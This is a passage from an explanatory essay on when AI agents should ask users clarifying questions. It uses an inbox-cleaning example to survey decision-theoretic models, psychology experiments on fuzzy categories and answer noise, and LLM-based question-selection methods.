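LookOut also lets users set the thresholds directly. This is convenient, but Horvitz notes that any choice of thresholds implies a set of utilities. In the inbox example, a user who told the agent to delete without asking from 0.9 upwards would be implying, perhaps without realizing it, that the harm of losing an email is 3. The right thresholds also change with circumstances. When the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted action is worse, so the system should require a higher probability before acting. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the threshold should fall.

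Horvitz's advice to reduce the cost of wrong guesses is at least as useful as the thresholds, and for many inboxes a good undo button would help more than better questions. Suppose the agent moves messages to a folder from which the user can recover them, and this reduces the cost of wrongly removing an email from 20 to 2. The range of probabilities in which a question is worth asking then narrows to between 0.3 and 0.85. If the cost falls below about 0.43, asking about a single email is never worthwhile, and the agent should guess and let the user correct it.

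### One answer for many emails

An agent that thinks a receipt is 20% likely to be promotional should keep it, with an expected loss of 0.2, rather than ask a question that carries a penalty of 0.3. But if all 40 receipts share the same answer, keeping them has an expected loss of 8, which one reliable answer removes. Asking now yields a net gain of 7.7, although the agent is no more uncertain than before. Asking would be justified even with two receipts, because the expected loss from keeping both is 0.4.

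A rule question can therefore be worth asking about a category even when no label question about it is. The gain depends on the same answer applying to every receipt. If the user says "yes, delete receipts" but has forgotten two that they need for a warranty claim, deleting all 40 receipts causes a loss of 40, compared with 38 for keeping them all. A forgotten exception to "no, keep receipts" causes a loss of only 1. The agent therefore has good reason to check a few receipts before acting on a "yes", but very little reason to do so after a "no".

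### What answer noise does to the range

Suppose now that the user's answer is wrong with probability ε, whichever answer is right. An agent that follows the answer deletes a wanted email with probability (1 − *p*)ε and keeps a promotional one with probability *p*ε. For an email that the agent would otherwise keep, the question is worth

$$p-\big[\,p\,\varepsilon+20(1-p)\,\varepsilon\,\big]$$

as long as this is positive. If it isn't, the agent does better to ignore the answer, and the question is worth nothing. A similar calculation applies to emails that the agent would otherwise delete. With a question cost of 0.3, the range in which asking pays is as follows.

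| Answer noise | Ask if *p* is above | and below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.300 | 0.985 |
| 5% | 0.667 | 0.982 |
| 10% | 0.793 | 0.978 |
| 20% | 0.896 | 0.969 |
| 30% | 0.940 | 0.958 |

Nearly all of the shrinkage is at the lower end, because the most harmful error is a mistaken "yes" about an email the user probably wanted. Above 34% noise, no question about a single email is worth asking.

Noise can also make the question about the 40 receipts worthless. At 10% noise, a "yes" raises the probability that they are promotional from 20% to 69%, well short of the 95% the agent needs before deleting, so it will keep the receipts whatever the user replies. The question still provides 0.36 bits of information, but its value falls from 8 to zero. One answer would be enough only if the noise were below about 1.2%.

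### Looking further than one question

The agent should not give up on the receipts at that point. Suppose it asks up to three questions, stops at the first "no", and deletes the receipts only after three "yes" answers, which raise the probability to 99.5%. On average, this plan saves about 5.2 and needs 1.4 questions, which cost 0.43. The plan is therefore well worth its cost even though a single question has no value on its own, provided that the errors are independent rather than persistent.

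Boutilier identified this as the weakness of asking only when the next question pays for itself. If no single answer can change the decision, an agent that looks one question ahead will never start. The remedy is to value each question by what the agent could do afterwards, including asking again:

$$V(b)=\min\Big\{\min_a \mathbb{E}_b[\text{cost}(a)],\;\; \min_q\Big[c+\sum_y P(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)\Big]\Big\}$$

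*V*(*b*) is the lowest expected total cost of questions and mistakes that the agent can achieve from belief *b*. The agent stops asking when the left-hand term is smaller. Boutilier's model is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of acting in steps when the true state is hidden. The hidden state is what the user wants, questions provide evidence about it at a cost, and the final decision ends the process. Solving the equation is hard because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Boutilier approximates the solution in advance so the agent can respond quickly once the conversation starts.

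Chajewska and colleagues use a simpler procedure. It picks the question with the highest one-step value of information, but it decides when to stop based on the expected loss, which is the average gap between its recommendation and the best one for that person. No series of questions can save more than the expected loss, so an agent in the inbox can safely stop once the expected loss falls below 0.3, the cost of one question. But if a user answers at random, the expected loss on the receipts stays at 8 and the agent never stops, so it also needs a limit on the number of questions.

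Chajewska and colleagues tested the procedure on decisions about prenatal tests that carry a risk of miscarriage, using preferences that an earlier study had recorded from 51 pregnant women. The model had 108 possible outcomes, and each question asked whether a woman would prefer one of them for certain or a gamble between the best and worst. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the procedure needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and lost 0.01 to 0.04 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. The stricter threshold took 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the loss to between 0.001 and 0.015. Some women needed 16 questions under either threshold. The answers came from the recorded preferences, so the experiment didn't test how well frightened people answer such questions.

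The procedure may also avoid a problem with binary search, which ends up asking about cases the user can't decide. People answer such gambles least reliably near their indifference point, where the two options seem equally good. On average, the procedure's first question was 0.41 away from that point, its second 0.21 and its third 0.13. It could keep this distance because it chose questions where the medical recommendation would change, and the woman herself may not be undecided there. Something similar should happen in the inbox. Because losing an email is so harmful, the most valuable questions are about emails the agent thinks are about 95% likely to be promotional, and a user will presumably find many of those easy.

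All of these rules need probabilities. Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* uses none and instead chooses questions that reduce the worst-case loss. Keeping the 40 receipts can be at most 40 worse than the best choice, and deleting them can be at most 800 worse, so the agent keeps them and values an answer by how far it reduces the 40. This protects the user from an agent with badly wrong probabilities. But it gives a one-in-a-thousand possibility the same weight as an even chance, so the agent will ask some questions that have little point.

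### Estimating the value with a language model

The formulas assume that somebody has supplied hypotheses and probabilities. Dong and colleagues get both judgements and forecasts from a language model. At each turn, their agent

1. takes a small set of candidate questions, each with a fixed list of possible answers;
2. has the model state a probability for each hypothesis about what the user wants;
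3. has the model predict how likely each answer would be under each hypothesis, and re-estimate the probabilities as if the user had given that answer;
4. calculates each question's value of information and subtracts its cost;
5. asks the best question if the result is positive, and otherwise acts.

Dong and colleagues ran this in four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both well behind current models. In the first, the agent identified an animal from a list of 100 by asking yes-or-no questions, for a reward of 1. In the second, it chose among 15 medical conditions, starting from a real conversation between doctor and patient, for a reward of 10. In the third, it saw a traveller's five previous choices of flight and had to predict which of three new flights the traveller would prefer. In the fourth, it shopped on a simulated website after the researchers had removed details such as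 size and colour from the request.

The main alternative was a confidence threshold, under which an agent asks questions until it is, for example, 90% sure. The inbox example shows why this rule handles unequal costs poorly. The agent is equally confident about an email that is 95% likely to be promotional and one that is 5% likely to be, so it acts on both without asking. But deleting the first has an expected cost of 1, compared with 0.05 for keeping the second. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, the value-of-information agent asked several more questions about a diagnosis than a confidence threshold allowed, at the same cost per question, because a correct diagnosis earned ten times the reward of a correct answer about an animal.

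On a mixture of the animal and medical games, with a question cost of 0.01, the value-of-information agent scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. (The maximum score for one game is 10, so these must be sums over several games.) Dong and colleagues report that the agent matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of the 20 conditions in their main comparison, across all tasks, models and costs. The agent fails in their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the mixed games.

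| Question cost | Best alternative | Its score | Value-of-information agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The comparison puts the value-of-information agent at a disadvantage, because Dong and colleagues tried nine settings of the alternative and picked the best at each cost, while a designer wouldn't know in advance which to use. The agent's losses at 0.10 and 0.20 still matter, because restraint is most useful when questions cost this much. An agent that never asks scores 0, and one with accurate probabilities would on average do at least as well, because it would ask only when it expected to gain. The score of −0.96 suggests that the value-of-information agent overestimated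 the gain from its questions. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diagnoses, where the high reward makes an overestimate especially likely to lead to unnecessary questions.

Two simplifications limit the result further. The agent looks only one question ahead, so Boutilier's objection applies to it. It also treats every question as an equal burden, though the tenth question in a row surely burdens a user more than the first. The formula can accommodate a rising burden, but someone would have to measure how fast it rises.

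### Average benefit and unusual users

An agent that has just met a user must base its probabilities on other people. If 99% of users would delete the clothes shop's announcements, the agent should delete them without asking, because the expected loss is only 0.2 per email. But the whole loss falls on the one user in a hundred who would keep the announcements, and who loses 20 for each one deleted.

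In *When to Ask a Question* (2026), Park, Donahue and Raghavan study this effect in a simple model. Each user has *n* yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two clusters. Preferences start as all "yes" in one cluster and all "no" in the other, and then each of a user's preferences flips with some fixed probability. The system asks about *k* preferences and guesses the rest. The user's utility starts at *n* and falls by one for each question and each wrong guess.

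When clusters are equal in size, one question can be very informative because the answer indicates which cluster the user belongs to. With ten preferences, guessing without asking gets five right on average. Asking about one preference and guessing that the other nine match the answer does better if each preference flips with a probability below one third. Above that, the answer reveals too little about the other preferences, and asking no questions is best.

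Asking no questions can also be best when the clusters are very unequal in size, however consistent people are. Suppose there are six kinds of email, 90% of users would delete all six, and 10% would keep all six. If the agent asks nothing and deletes everything, the majority get a utility of 6 and the minority get 0, for an average of 5.4. If it asks one question, everybody gets 5. Asking nothing gives the higher average, but only the majority benefit. Park and colleagues conclude that maximising average utility systematically under-serves minorities, even when one question would identify them.

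They therefore also consider measures of welfare that give extra weight to users who do badly, with a parameter γ setting how much. At γ = 0 only the average counts, and as γ grows the measure approaches the utility of the worst-off user. They tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, where the system had to work out which two each person liked best. They counted each question as 0.3 of a mistake. Average utility was highest after four questions. At γ = 5 the best number rose to nine, and at γ = 10 it was best to ask about all ten.

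More concern for equality doesn't always mean more questions, though. In the two-cluster model, the best number of questions first rises with γ and then falls back to zero, partly because each question reduces welfare as much as a mistake does, and asking about everything leaves everybody with nothing. The sushi questions reduced welfare little enough that a full interview still left people with some. The sushi data also give a practical example of Boutilier's point, because average welfare didn't rise above its starting level until the third question. A system that judged this series one question at a time would have asked none.

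Park and colleagues assume that the system knows how preferences are distributed and that questions are equally burdensome for everyone. Both assumptions make the system's task easier. It probably has the least data on users with unusual tastes, and some of those users may also find questions harder to answer.

### Several agents and one person

So far the question cost has been a fixed number, but it depends on who else wants the person's attention. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) consider several agents that work for one person, each lacking one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records (an inbox agent might look through emails the user deleted last year), work on the parts of its task that don't need the information, or wait. It can do any of these while a question is pending. The person is available only some of the time and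 answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, notifications and answers all have costs.

When an agent has nothing left to do but search or ask, its best policy is to ask after a certain number of failed searches, because each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. In one worked case, the records contain the answer with probability 0.6, and each search has a 0.5 chance of finding it if it is there. The agent should ask at once if notifying the person costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three if it costs 8. It may keep searching while it waits for a reply and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

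When an agent has other work to do, asking the person early can be better than searching for the answer first, because a search takes time the agent could spend on that work, whereas the person can answer while the agent works. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, giving the agent one extra unit of work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75 under the optimal policy. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses the person's time.

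Wang and colleagues prove that when several agents have questions for a person, no score computed for each question separately can always identify the right one to answer first. Their proof uses three tasks whose agents are otherwise idle. Delay on task A costs 4 per period, and a search has a 75% chance of finding the answer. Delay on task B costs 1 per period, and a search has a 10% chance. Delay on task C costs 0.5 per period, and only the person can supply the answer. The lowest expected total costs are as follows.

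| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer the urgent question, A. When C joins them, answering A first would probably leave both B and C in the queue. The person should instead answer B while A's agent searches, since the search will probably succeed and free the person for C. Adding C reverses the order of A and B without changing either task, so a score computed from each task alone can't give the right order in both cases.

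Wang and colleagues' policy estimates the extra loss from delay when each pair of tasks shares the person, then adds up these estimates. Suppose two agents can only wait, each period of delay adds a loss of 4 for one and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the estimated extra loss is 2. Over 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's loss averaged 0.07% above the optimum. This loss was 18% to 31% lower than under three simple rules, such as "always ask" or "search once, then ask".

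Much of that gain comes from weighing searches against questions sensibly, and less from coordination. A policy that did this weighing for each agent separately and ignored the queue came within 1.24% of the optimum on average, although in the worst case it was 21% above. Coordination matters more when there are more agents. The saving over the uncoordinated policy grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. In a trial where language-model agents chose suppliers and a script played the person, the saving when searches were expensive was 11.2% if the person was seldom available and zero if the person was always available. The 11.2% figure comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the saving varied widely among them.

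The model leaves out the choice that opened this section, because its agents never act on a guess. Each agent must eventually find the answer or get it from the person, and every answer is correct. An inbox agent could instead keep the doubtful receipts without asking, and let the person deal with other agents' questions. When many questions are waiting, the cost of asking its own rises above 0.3, and if that cost exceeds 8, the agent should leave the 40 receipts where they are.

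## Experiments on people: how firm their category lines are

Suppose that on Monday the user tells the agent to delete an issue of the charity's newsletter, and on Thursday tells it to keep the same issue. The user may not have a settled judgement, although in the calculations so far one of these answers had to be wrong. Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people the same category questions more than once, and their results allow three explanations for the user's change of answer.

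A user who gives different answers about charity newsletters on two days may have a fixed line and have misreported it once. Or being promotional may be a matter of degree, so any sharp line through the inbox is a convention and neither answer is a mistake. Or the user may have had no view about charity newsletters until the agent asked, and made one up from whatever came to mind. If the line is fixed, the agent should repeat the question and average the answers. If the category is graded, it should accept "unsure" and record a range of doubtful emails. If the user is still forming a standard, it should show them varied emails before asking them to decide, and let them revise their answer.

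### Where answers change

In 1973 the linguist William Labov reported experiments in which people named drawings of cup-like containers. They readily called a container a cup if it was about as wide as it was deep. As the containers got wider, more people switched to "bowl", but not all at the same width. People were also more likely to say "bowl" if they imagined the container full of mashed potatoes rather than coffee. Labov found more disagreement over unusual shapes than typical ones, as Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*.

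McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, used ordinary nouns instead of drawings. Thirty students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a category (is an apple a fruit?), and made the same decisions again some weeks later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about intermediate items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers. According to a summary quoted in the online essay *Concepts Don’t Work That Way*, they changed 22% of their answers for intermediate items and under 3% for clear ones. General carelessness can't explain this, since the same students were consistent about the clear items.

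Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of these items. The share of students who said "yes" rose smoothly with typicality, with no jump between non-members and members. For 324 items, about two thirds, between 5% and 95% of students said "yes". The lists deliberately included many intermediate items, so this figure can't be used to estimate how much of an inbox is borderline. After an adjustment for differences between the lists, typicality alone accounted for about 86% of the variation in the answers.

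This suggests that an agent can do fairly well by sorting the inbox from least to most promotional before it asks anything. But the exceptions followed a pattern. Students were less willing to call whales and porpoises fish than their typicality ratings predicted, and more willing to call tomatoes and olives fruit. Hampton attributes this to people relying more on appearance when they rate typicality and more on an item's underlying nature when they decide membership. By the same logic, an agent that scores emails by how promotional they look will probably misplace an order confirmation laid out like an advertisement.

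### Is there a fixed line behind the noise?

A smooth curve for 30 students could hide 30 sharp lines in different places. To find out, researchers have to check whether each person sticks to their answers. Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012), in *The Rumsfeld Effect*, asked students whether chess is a sport and asked again two weeks later. Among those who could answer only yes or no, 58% of the answers were "no". If every student had been 58% likely to say "no" each time, regardless of their other answer, only 51% would have given the same answer twice (0.58² + 0.42²), but 83% did. Most of the disagreement about chess was therefore between people who each had a fairly stable view.

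Marti and colleagues found stable differences between people on a much larger scale. They recruited 1,799 people online and assigned each of them an animal or a US politician. Each person answered 36 questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?", then answered them all again, giving the same answer 88% of the time. Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model to group people who had answered alike, allowing for this inconsistency. In samples of up to 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. The estimated chance that two random people shared a version was 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged features instead of similarity. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful.

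One of the headline figures from Marti and colleagues is an average agreement between people of 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across words. They take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But on a question with two options, random pairs must agree at least about half the time, whatever the split, so 33% can't be plain agreement and the measure is probably something else. The evidence from the groupings doesn't depend on this figure. The experiment also tested judgements of similarity and features, not membership, and people gave both answers in one sitting, so they could have remembered the first when giving the second.

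The participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. They typically guessed about two thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. A user with an unusual idea of "promotional" therefore probably thinks most people share it, and is unlikely to warn the agent about it.

The evidence so far fits a user who has their own line but reports it imperfectly, and the answer noise can be roughly estimated. If each answer is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε). McCloskey and Glucksberg's 22% on intermediate items then corresponds to noise of about 13%, and their 3% on clear items to at most 1.5%. If the noise were 13% on every question, the information limit for the sorted inbox would be about 22 questions instead of ten.

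With 13% noise, a single answer about a borderline email isn't enough to justify deleting it. Suppose the agent thinks a newsletter is 50% likely to be promotional. One "yes" raises that to 87%, below the 95% the agent needs before deleting. A second, independent "yes" raises it to 98%. Asking twice in a row won't produce an independent answer, because the user will remember the first one, but asking again some days later might.

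An AI system might also learn from how quickly and confidently a user answers. Koriat and Sorka (2015), in *The construction of categorization judgments*, asked 33 students the same 100 category questions seven times, over two sessions a week apart. On average, students repeated their first answer 89% of the time. Their speed and confidence the first time partly predicted which answers they would repeat.

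| First answer | Average time | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated in at least three of the next six rounds | 4.1 seconds | 86 |
| Repeated in two or fewer | 6.1 seconds | 62 |

An agent can notice a long pause before "yes, delete it" without asking an extra question, and the pause gives it some reason to check. But students' response times were only weakly correlated with whether they later repeated an answer (−0.25 on average), and they sometimes reversed even answers they had given with 100% confidence. A real user may also have paused for an unrelated reason, such as answering the phone.

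### A matter of degree

Another natural explanation for the smooth curve is that membership itself comes in degrees. Philosophers approach the question through the sorites paradox. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, gives a version about height. A man one metre tall is not tall, and adding a tenth of a millimetre can't make him tall. Repeating this step often enough seems to show that nobody is tall. Some philosophers conclude that there is an exact but unknowable height at which a man becomes tall. Others accept degrees of truth, or a middle zone in which "he is tall" is neither true nor false.

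These positions make different predictions about the answer "unsure". If the user's category has a recognisable middle zone, the user should put the newsletter there on Monday and again on Thursday. Forcing them to choose between "delete" and "keep" would create inconsistency that a third option would remove. If there is an exact line that the user doesn't know, "unsure" should also be stable, as it is for someone who doesn't know the population of Norway.

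Hampton and colleagues tested this. In their first experiment, 32 students judged 150 statements twice, a week apart. Half the students could answer only "true" or "false". The other half could say that they were 100% sure a statement was true, 100% sure it was false, or not sure either way. Repeating one of three answers is harder than repeating one of two, so the researchers reduced the three answers to two in separate analyses, first "100% true" versus anything else, then "100% false" versus anything else. They compared the consistency in each analysis with that of the two-option group.

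| Type of statement | Consistency with two options | Consistency with "unsure" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 82% | 90% |
| Category membership | 82% | 81% |
| The student's own life | 88% | 86% |

The third option improved consistency for facts but not for categories. Students who were unsure about a fact were unsure again a week later 80% of the time, compared with about half the time for a category. In a larger experiment with 62 students and 132 category items, consistency was 83.2% with two options and 83.6% with three. Personal beliefs, aspirations, and likes and dislikes showed the same pattern as categories in further experiments, although Hampton and colleagues tested each only once.

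They explain the difference by what people find in memory. Someone who knows nothing about a factual question finds nothing, and will still find nothing next week, whereas someone deciding whether an olive is a fruit always finds a few considerations, weighs them and checks whether they add up to enough. Asking for certainty raises the amount required, but the weighing varies as much as before. The user's doubt about the newsletter is therefore unlike ignorance of a fact. This counts against an exact but unknown line, and also against a middle zone with clear edges, because those edges seem to be as blurred as the single line they were meant to replace.

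This weakens the case for recording a band of "unsure" emails as a lasting fact about the user. Offering an "unsure" option is still useful for deletion, because it makes people more cautious about saying "yes". When students could answer "maybe", 23% said chess was a sport, compared with 42% when they had to choose. An agent that deletes only what the user calls "definitely promotional" will delete fewer borderline emails, which is better because wrongly deleting an email does more harm than wrongly keeping one. Even a "definitely" can change, since people in the category experiments switched between a certain "yes" and a certain "no" in 4% to 7% of cases.

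If a category is graded, someone has to decide where to draw the line. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato counted as a vegetable for tax purposes. According to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*, people in an experiment by Hampton narrowly excluded tomatoes from the vegetables and narrowly included seaweed. The court had to choose one or the other because the customs office could only charge the duty or not charge it. An agent that is clearing out a user's mail also has to either delete each item or keep it. It can ask the user for a decision ("for this clean-up, does charity mail stay?") without assuming that the answer describes a boundary that already existed.

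### A standard made while answering

Koriat and Sorka go further and propose that people generally construct category judgements on the spot. They asked nine people to write down what came to mind when deciding whether an egg is an animal. The reasons in favour included that eggs come from chickens and that strict vegans won't eat them, while the reasons against included that an egg can't breathe and may not have been fertilised. These reasons don't follow from any single principle, and the same person may think of different ones on different days.

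In their model, each question has a pool of such clues, which people with similar backgrounds largely share. A person draws clues one at a time and stops when three in a row favour the same answer. If that hasn't happened after seven clues, the person goes with the majority. Suppose 70% of the clues in the pool favour "yes". Without the early stop, seven random clues would produce a majority for "yes" about 87% of the time. The other 13% of answers would look exactly like answer noise, although the person has no stored verdict to misreport. Averaging repeated answers would still work, because it shows which answer most of the pool favours.

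Context can shift people's answers to borderline category questions by changing which clues come to mind. Koriat and Sorka asked 36 students ten such questions twice, once after a short passage describing a neutral everyday situation and once after a passage describing a situation meant to prompt the less common answer. That answer made up 42% of responses after the neutral passages and 64% after the prompting ones. The majority view reversed on three questions (whether dancing and fishing are sports, and whether architecture is a science). Students switched in the predicted direction on 36% of the questions and in the opposite direction on 4%, whereas pure noise would have moved answers in both directions about equally often.

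Students' confidence also varied with the passage they read. After a passage that favoured the less common answer, students who gave that answer had an average confidence of 83, compared with 72 for those who didn't. After a neutral passage, students who gave the less common answer were less confident than the others. An agent that asks a leading question may therefore get a confident answer, and can't use that confidence to detect that it led the user.

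People may have a sharp line for each purpose and waver only because the experimenter hasn't specified a purpose. If so, they should agree more when given a context. In Koriat and Sorka's data, the share of answers that departed from the majority was 32% without a context, 31% with a neutral one and 24% with a slanted one. The difference isn't statistically reliable. Nine questions are too few to settle the matter, but Koriat and Sorka cite a larger experiment in which adding context also failed to reduce vagueness. Telling the agent that the aim is to free up storage may well move the user's line without making it any sharper.

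Koriat and Sorka connect their model to research on preferences by Paul Slovic and others, who argue that people usually construct a preference when asked instead of retrieving it from memory. The evidence is that preferences shift with the task, the context and the person's goals. In the inbox example, the wording of a question therefore helps determine the answer. "Shall I clear out this charity mailing too?" makes the user think of clutter, while "Do you still want to hear from the hospice?" draws attention to the hospice. The agent should choose one neutral wording that states the purpose of the clean-up and use it throughout. Otherwise it may mistake the effect of its phrasing for a difference between two emails.

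### Standards that change as people label

The psychology students had no reason to settle on a consistent standard for what counts as furniture. People who label data for a machine often do need one, and labelling can change the standard they have. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this concept evolution. Someone sorting web pages into "travel" and "not travel" may accept an airline's home page, then see a page about airline shares and realise they had been thinking only of holidays. Their earlier labels now reflect a standard they no longer hold, so a system that learns from all the labels is learning from two different categories.

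Their remedy, structured labelling, lets people sort cases into groups under each label and rearrange them as they go. In the inbox, the user could put the newsletter in a group called "charities" under "delete", then move the whole group to "keep" on reaching a thank-you for a donation. The user can see past decisions in the groups and correct one in a single step instead of searching through old answers. In five experiments, including a controlled laboratory study, Kulesza and colleagues found that people labelled more consistently with this tool than with ordinary labelling. This is good evidence that the tool helps people apply a standard evenly, but weaker evidence that they end up with a better standard, since seeing past decisions could also encourage people to stick to a poor early one.

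The usual alternative is to write detailed instructions before labeling starts. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, point out that this can be prohibitively difficult even for seemingly simple concepts, and that gaps in the instructions lead workers to interpret the concept differently. Screening out "bad" workers doesn't help, because the ones who disagree may be honest and careful. Their system instead uses disagreements between workers to find the ambiguous cases, which the person who wants the labels can decide afterwards. *DynamicLabels* (Park, 2024) applies a similar idea to the set of labels itself. In a study with 16 machine-learning practitioners, feedback from crowd workers helped them notice conflicts and edge cases they might have overlooked. Instead of a crowd, an agent with one user could have several language models sort the inbox and show the user the emails on which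 they differ.

Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found a similar problem among people who grade the output of language models. Their tool, EvalGen, helps users write criteria for good output and generates candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for a language model. Users grade a sample of outputs while the checks are being generated, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those grades. Users needed criteria in order to grade, but grading helped them work out what their criteria were, an effect Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. This conflicts with the procedure's assumption that users know their criteria before they grade. Some criteria even seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them down in advance.

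This was a qualitative finding about one tool, and the rate of drift was not measured. Standards probably drift more slowly in an inbox, because the user has seen most kinds of email over the years, while a new system's output can be wrong in ways nobody has thought of. Drift is most likely for kinds of email that the user has only judged one message at a time. For example, they may have dealt with hundreds of receipts without ever asking themselves what they want to happen to receipts in general.

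How an agent should treat old answers depends on whether the user's answers vary because of noise or drift. Suppose a user answers "delete" on Monday and "keep" on Thursday. If the user's line is fixed and the difference is noise, both answers count equally, and the agent should collect more. If the user's standard has drifted, Thursday's answer replaces Monday's, and averaging the two produces a standard the user has never held. Drift also complicates scoring the agent against a single set of recorded answers, since some of its apparent mistakes will be the user's changes of mind.

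Binary search handles drift particularly badly because it asks its broadest question first, when the user has seen the fewest emails, and never returns to it. An agent could instead begin by showing six or eight varied messages from the doubtful part of the inbox, including a receipt, a newsletter and the dentist's offer, and ask for rulings only once the user has seen them all. This is an inference from the labelling studies, which didn't test it directly, and the extra reading adds to the user's effort. It makes most sense before a question about a rule that will apply to 40 emails at once.

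When two answers conflict, the agent usually can't tell whether the user made a mistake, was always unsure or has changed their mind. It can ask, "On Monday you wanted to delete this newsletter, and today you want to keep it. Which should I follow for charity mail from now on?" The user can then correct the mistake, choose a convention for a case they were unsure about, or say that their standard has changed. The agent should leave the newsletter in the inbox until they reply.

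## Experiments with simulated users: how language models choose questions

When a user changes their mind about the charity's newsletter, it is hard to tell whether the agent asked a poor question or the user gave an unstable answer. Many researchers avoid this problem by testing agents on a simulated user, usually a language model with a fixed hidden profile, so that differences in results come mostly from the questions.

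### The loop and where it breaks

An agent that relies on a language model to choose its questions about the inbox can repeat six steps:

1. The model proposes hypotheses, such as "anything that advertises something", "anything from a shop, receipts included" and "only mail with a discount offer".
2. The model proposes several questions.
3. For each question, the model predicts how likely each answer is under each hypothesis.
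4. The agent scores the questions from these predictions.
5. The agent asks the user the question with the highest score.
6. The agent discards hypotheses that conflict with the answer, or gives them less weight, and returns to the first step for replacements.

Dong and colleagues' agent scored questions by value of information. Most of the systems below instead use expected information gain, which measures how much a question should help identify the user's category but ignores how serious the mistakes would be.

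In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) describe the loop as shrinking a set of viable solutions. They call a request ambiguous if the user would reject some solutions that meet all its stated requirements. "Write a function to search for an item in a list" is ambiguous because the function could return the item's position or just report whether the item is there. Each answer from the user adds a requirement. A model can also be unsure about a request that isn't ambiguous, for instance because the task is too hard for it, and then the user's answers may not help. If all viable solutions are equally likely and the user answers truthfully, the best yes-or-no question divides them in half, as in the halving strategy. A question with more possible answers can reveal more, but in the extreme case the model lists every solution and leaves all the work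 of choosing to the user.

The first step fails when the user's real category isn't among the hypotheses. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) built a system that runs the loop on an ordinary model without further training, and found that language models tend to put too much confidence in a few hypotheses. They prompt the model for varied batches of hypotheses, remove duplicates and treat the rest as equally likely. When Kobalczyk and colleagues compared equal weights with the model's own probabilities, equal weights led to clearly better questions.

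In the second step, the agent can ask only the questions the model happens to write. Showing the model the current hypotheses helps it write questions that separate them, but those questions may suit the sampled hypotheses better than the user. Choudhury and colleagues found that this technique worked well in guessing games but less well for film tastes, where hypotheses overlap.

In the third and fourth steps, the agent has to allow for answers that would be unpredictable even if it knew the user's category. Hypotheses here are open-ended text, while a question has only a few possible answers, so BED-LLM measures uncertainty over the answers. With *N* equally likely hypotheses *h*₁ to *h*_N, its estimate is

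$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)\approx H\Big[\frac1N\sum_{n}p(y\mid h_n,q)\Big]-\frac1N\sum_{n}H\big[p(y\mid h_n,q)\big]$$

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the answer before it asks. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew the right hypothesis. The difference equals the fall in entropy over hypotheses defined earlier. Here is an invented example with four hypotheses, in bits:

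| Question | Chance of "yes" under each hypothesis | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the hypothesis were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the charity's newsletter promotional? | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Is the shoe-shop receipt promotional? | 90%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Is the clothes shop's sale promotional? | 99% under all four | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
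| Do you enjoy reading email? | 50% under all four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

An agent that looked only for unpredictable answers would rate the last question as highly as the first. According to Choudhury and colleagues, several earlier methods, including the one by Kobalczyk and colleagues, have this weakness because they assume that each hypothesis determines the answer.

Even with the earlier questions and answers in its prompt, a model still proposes hypotheses that contradict them, and does so more often as the conversation grows. BED-LLM therefore checks every hypothesis against every past answer and discards it if the model gives any of those answers too low a probability under that hypothesis. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) adopts a cut-off of 20% from BED-LLM. Suppose "no" has a probability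 of 10% under the right hypothesis, and the user says "no" by mistake. The agent then discards the right hypothesis and will reject it again whenever the model proposes it. As with binary search, lowering a hypothesis's weight would be safer than discarding it.

### Whether the calculation helps

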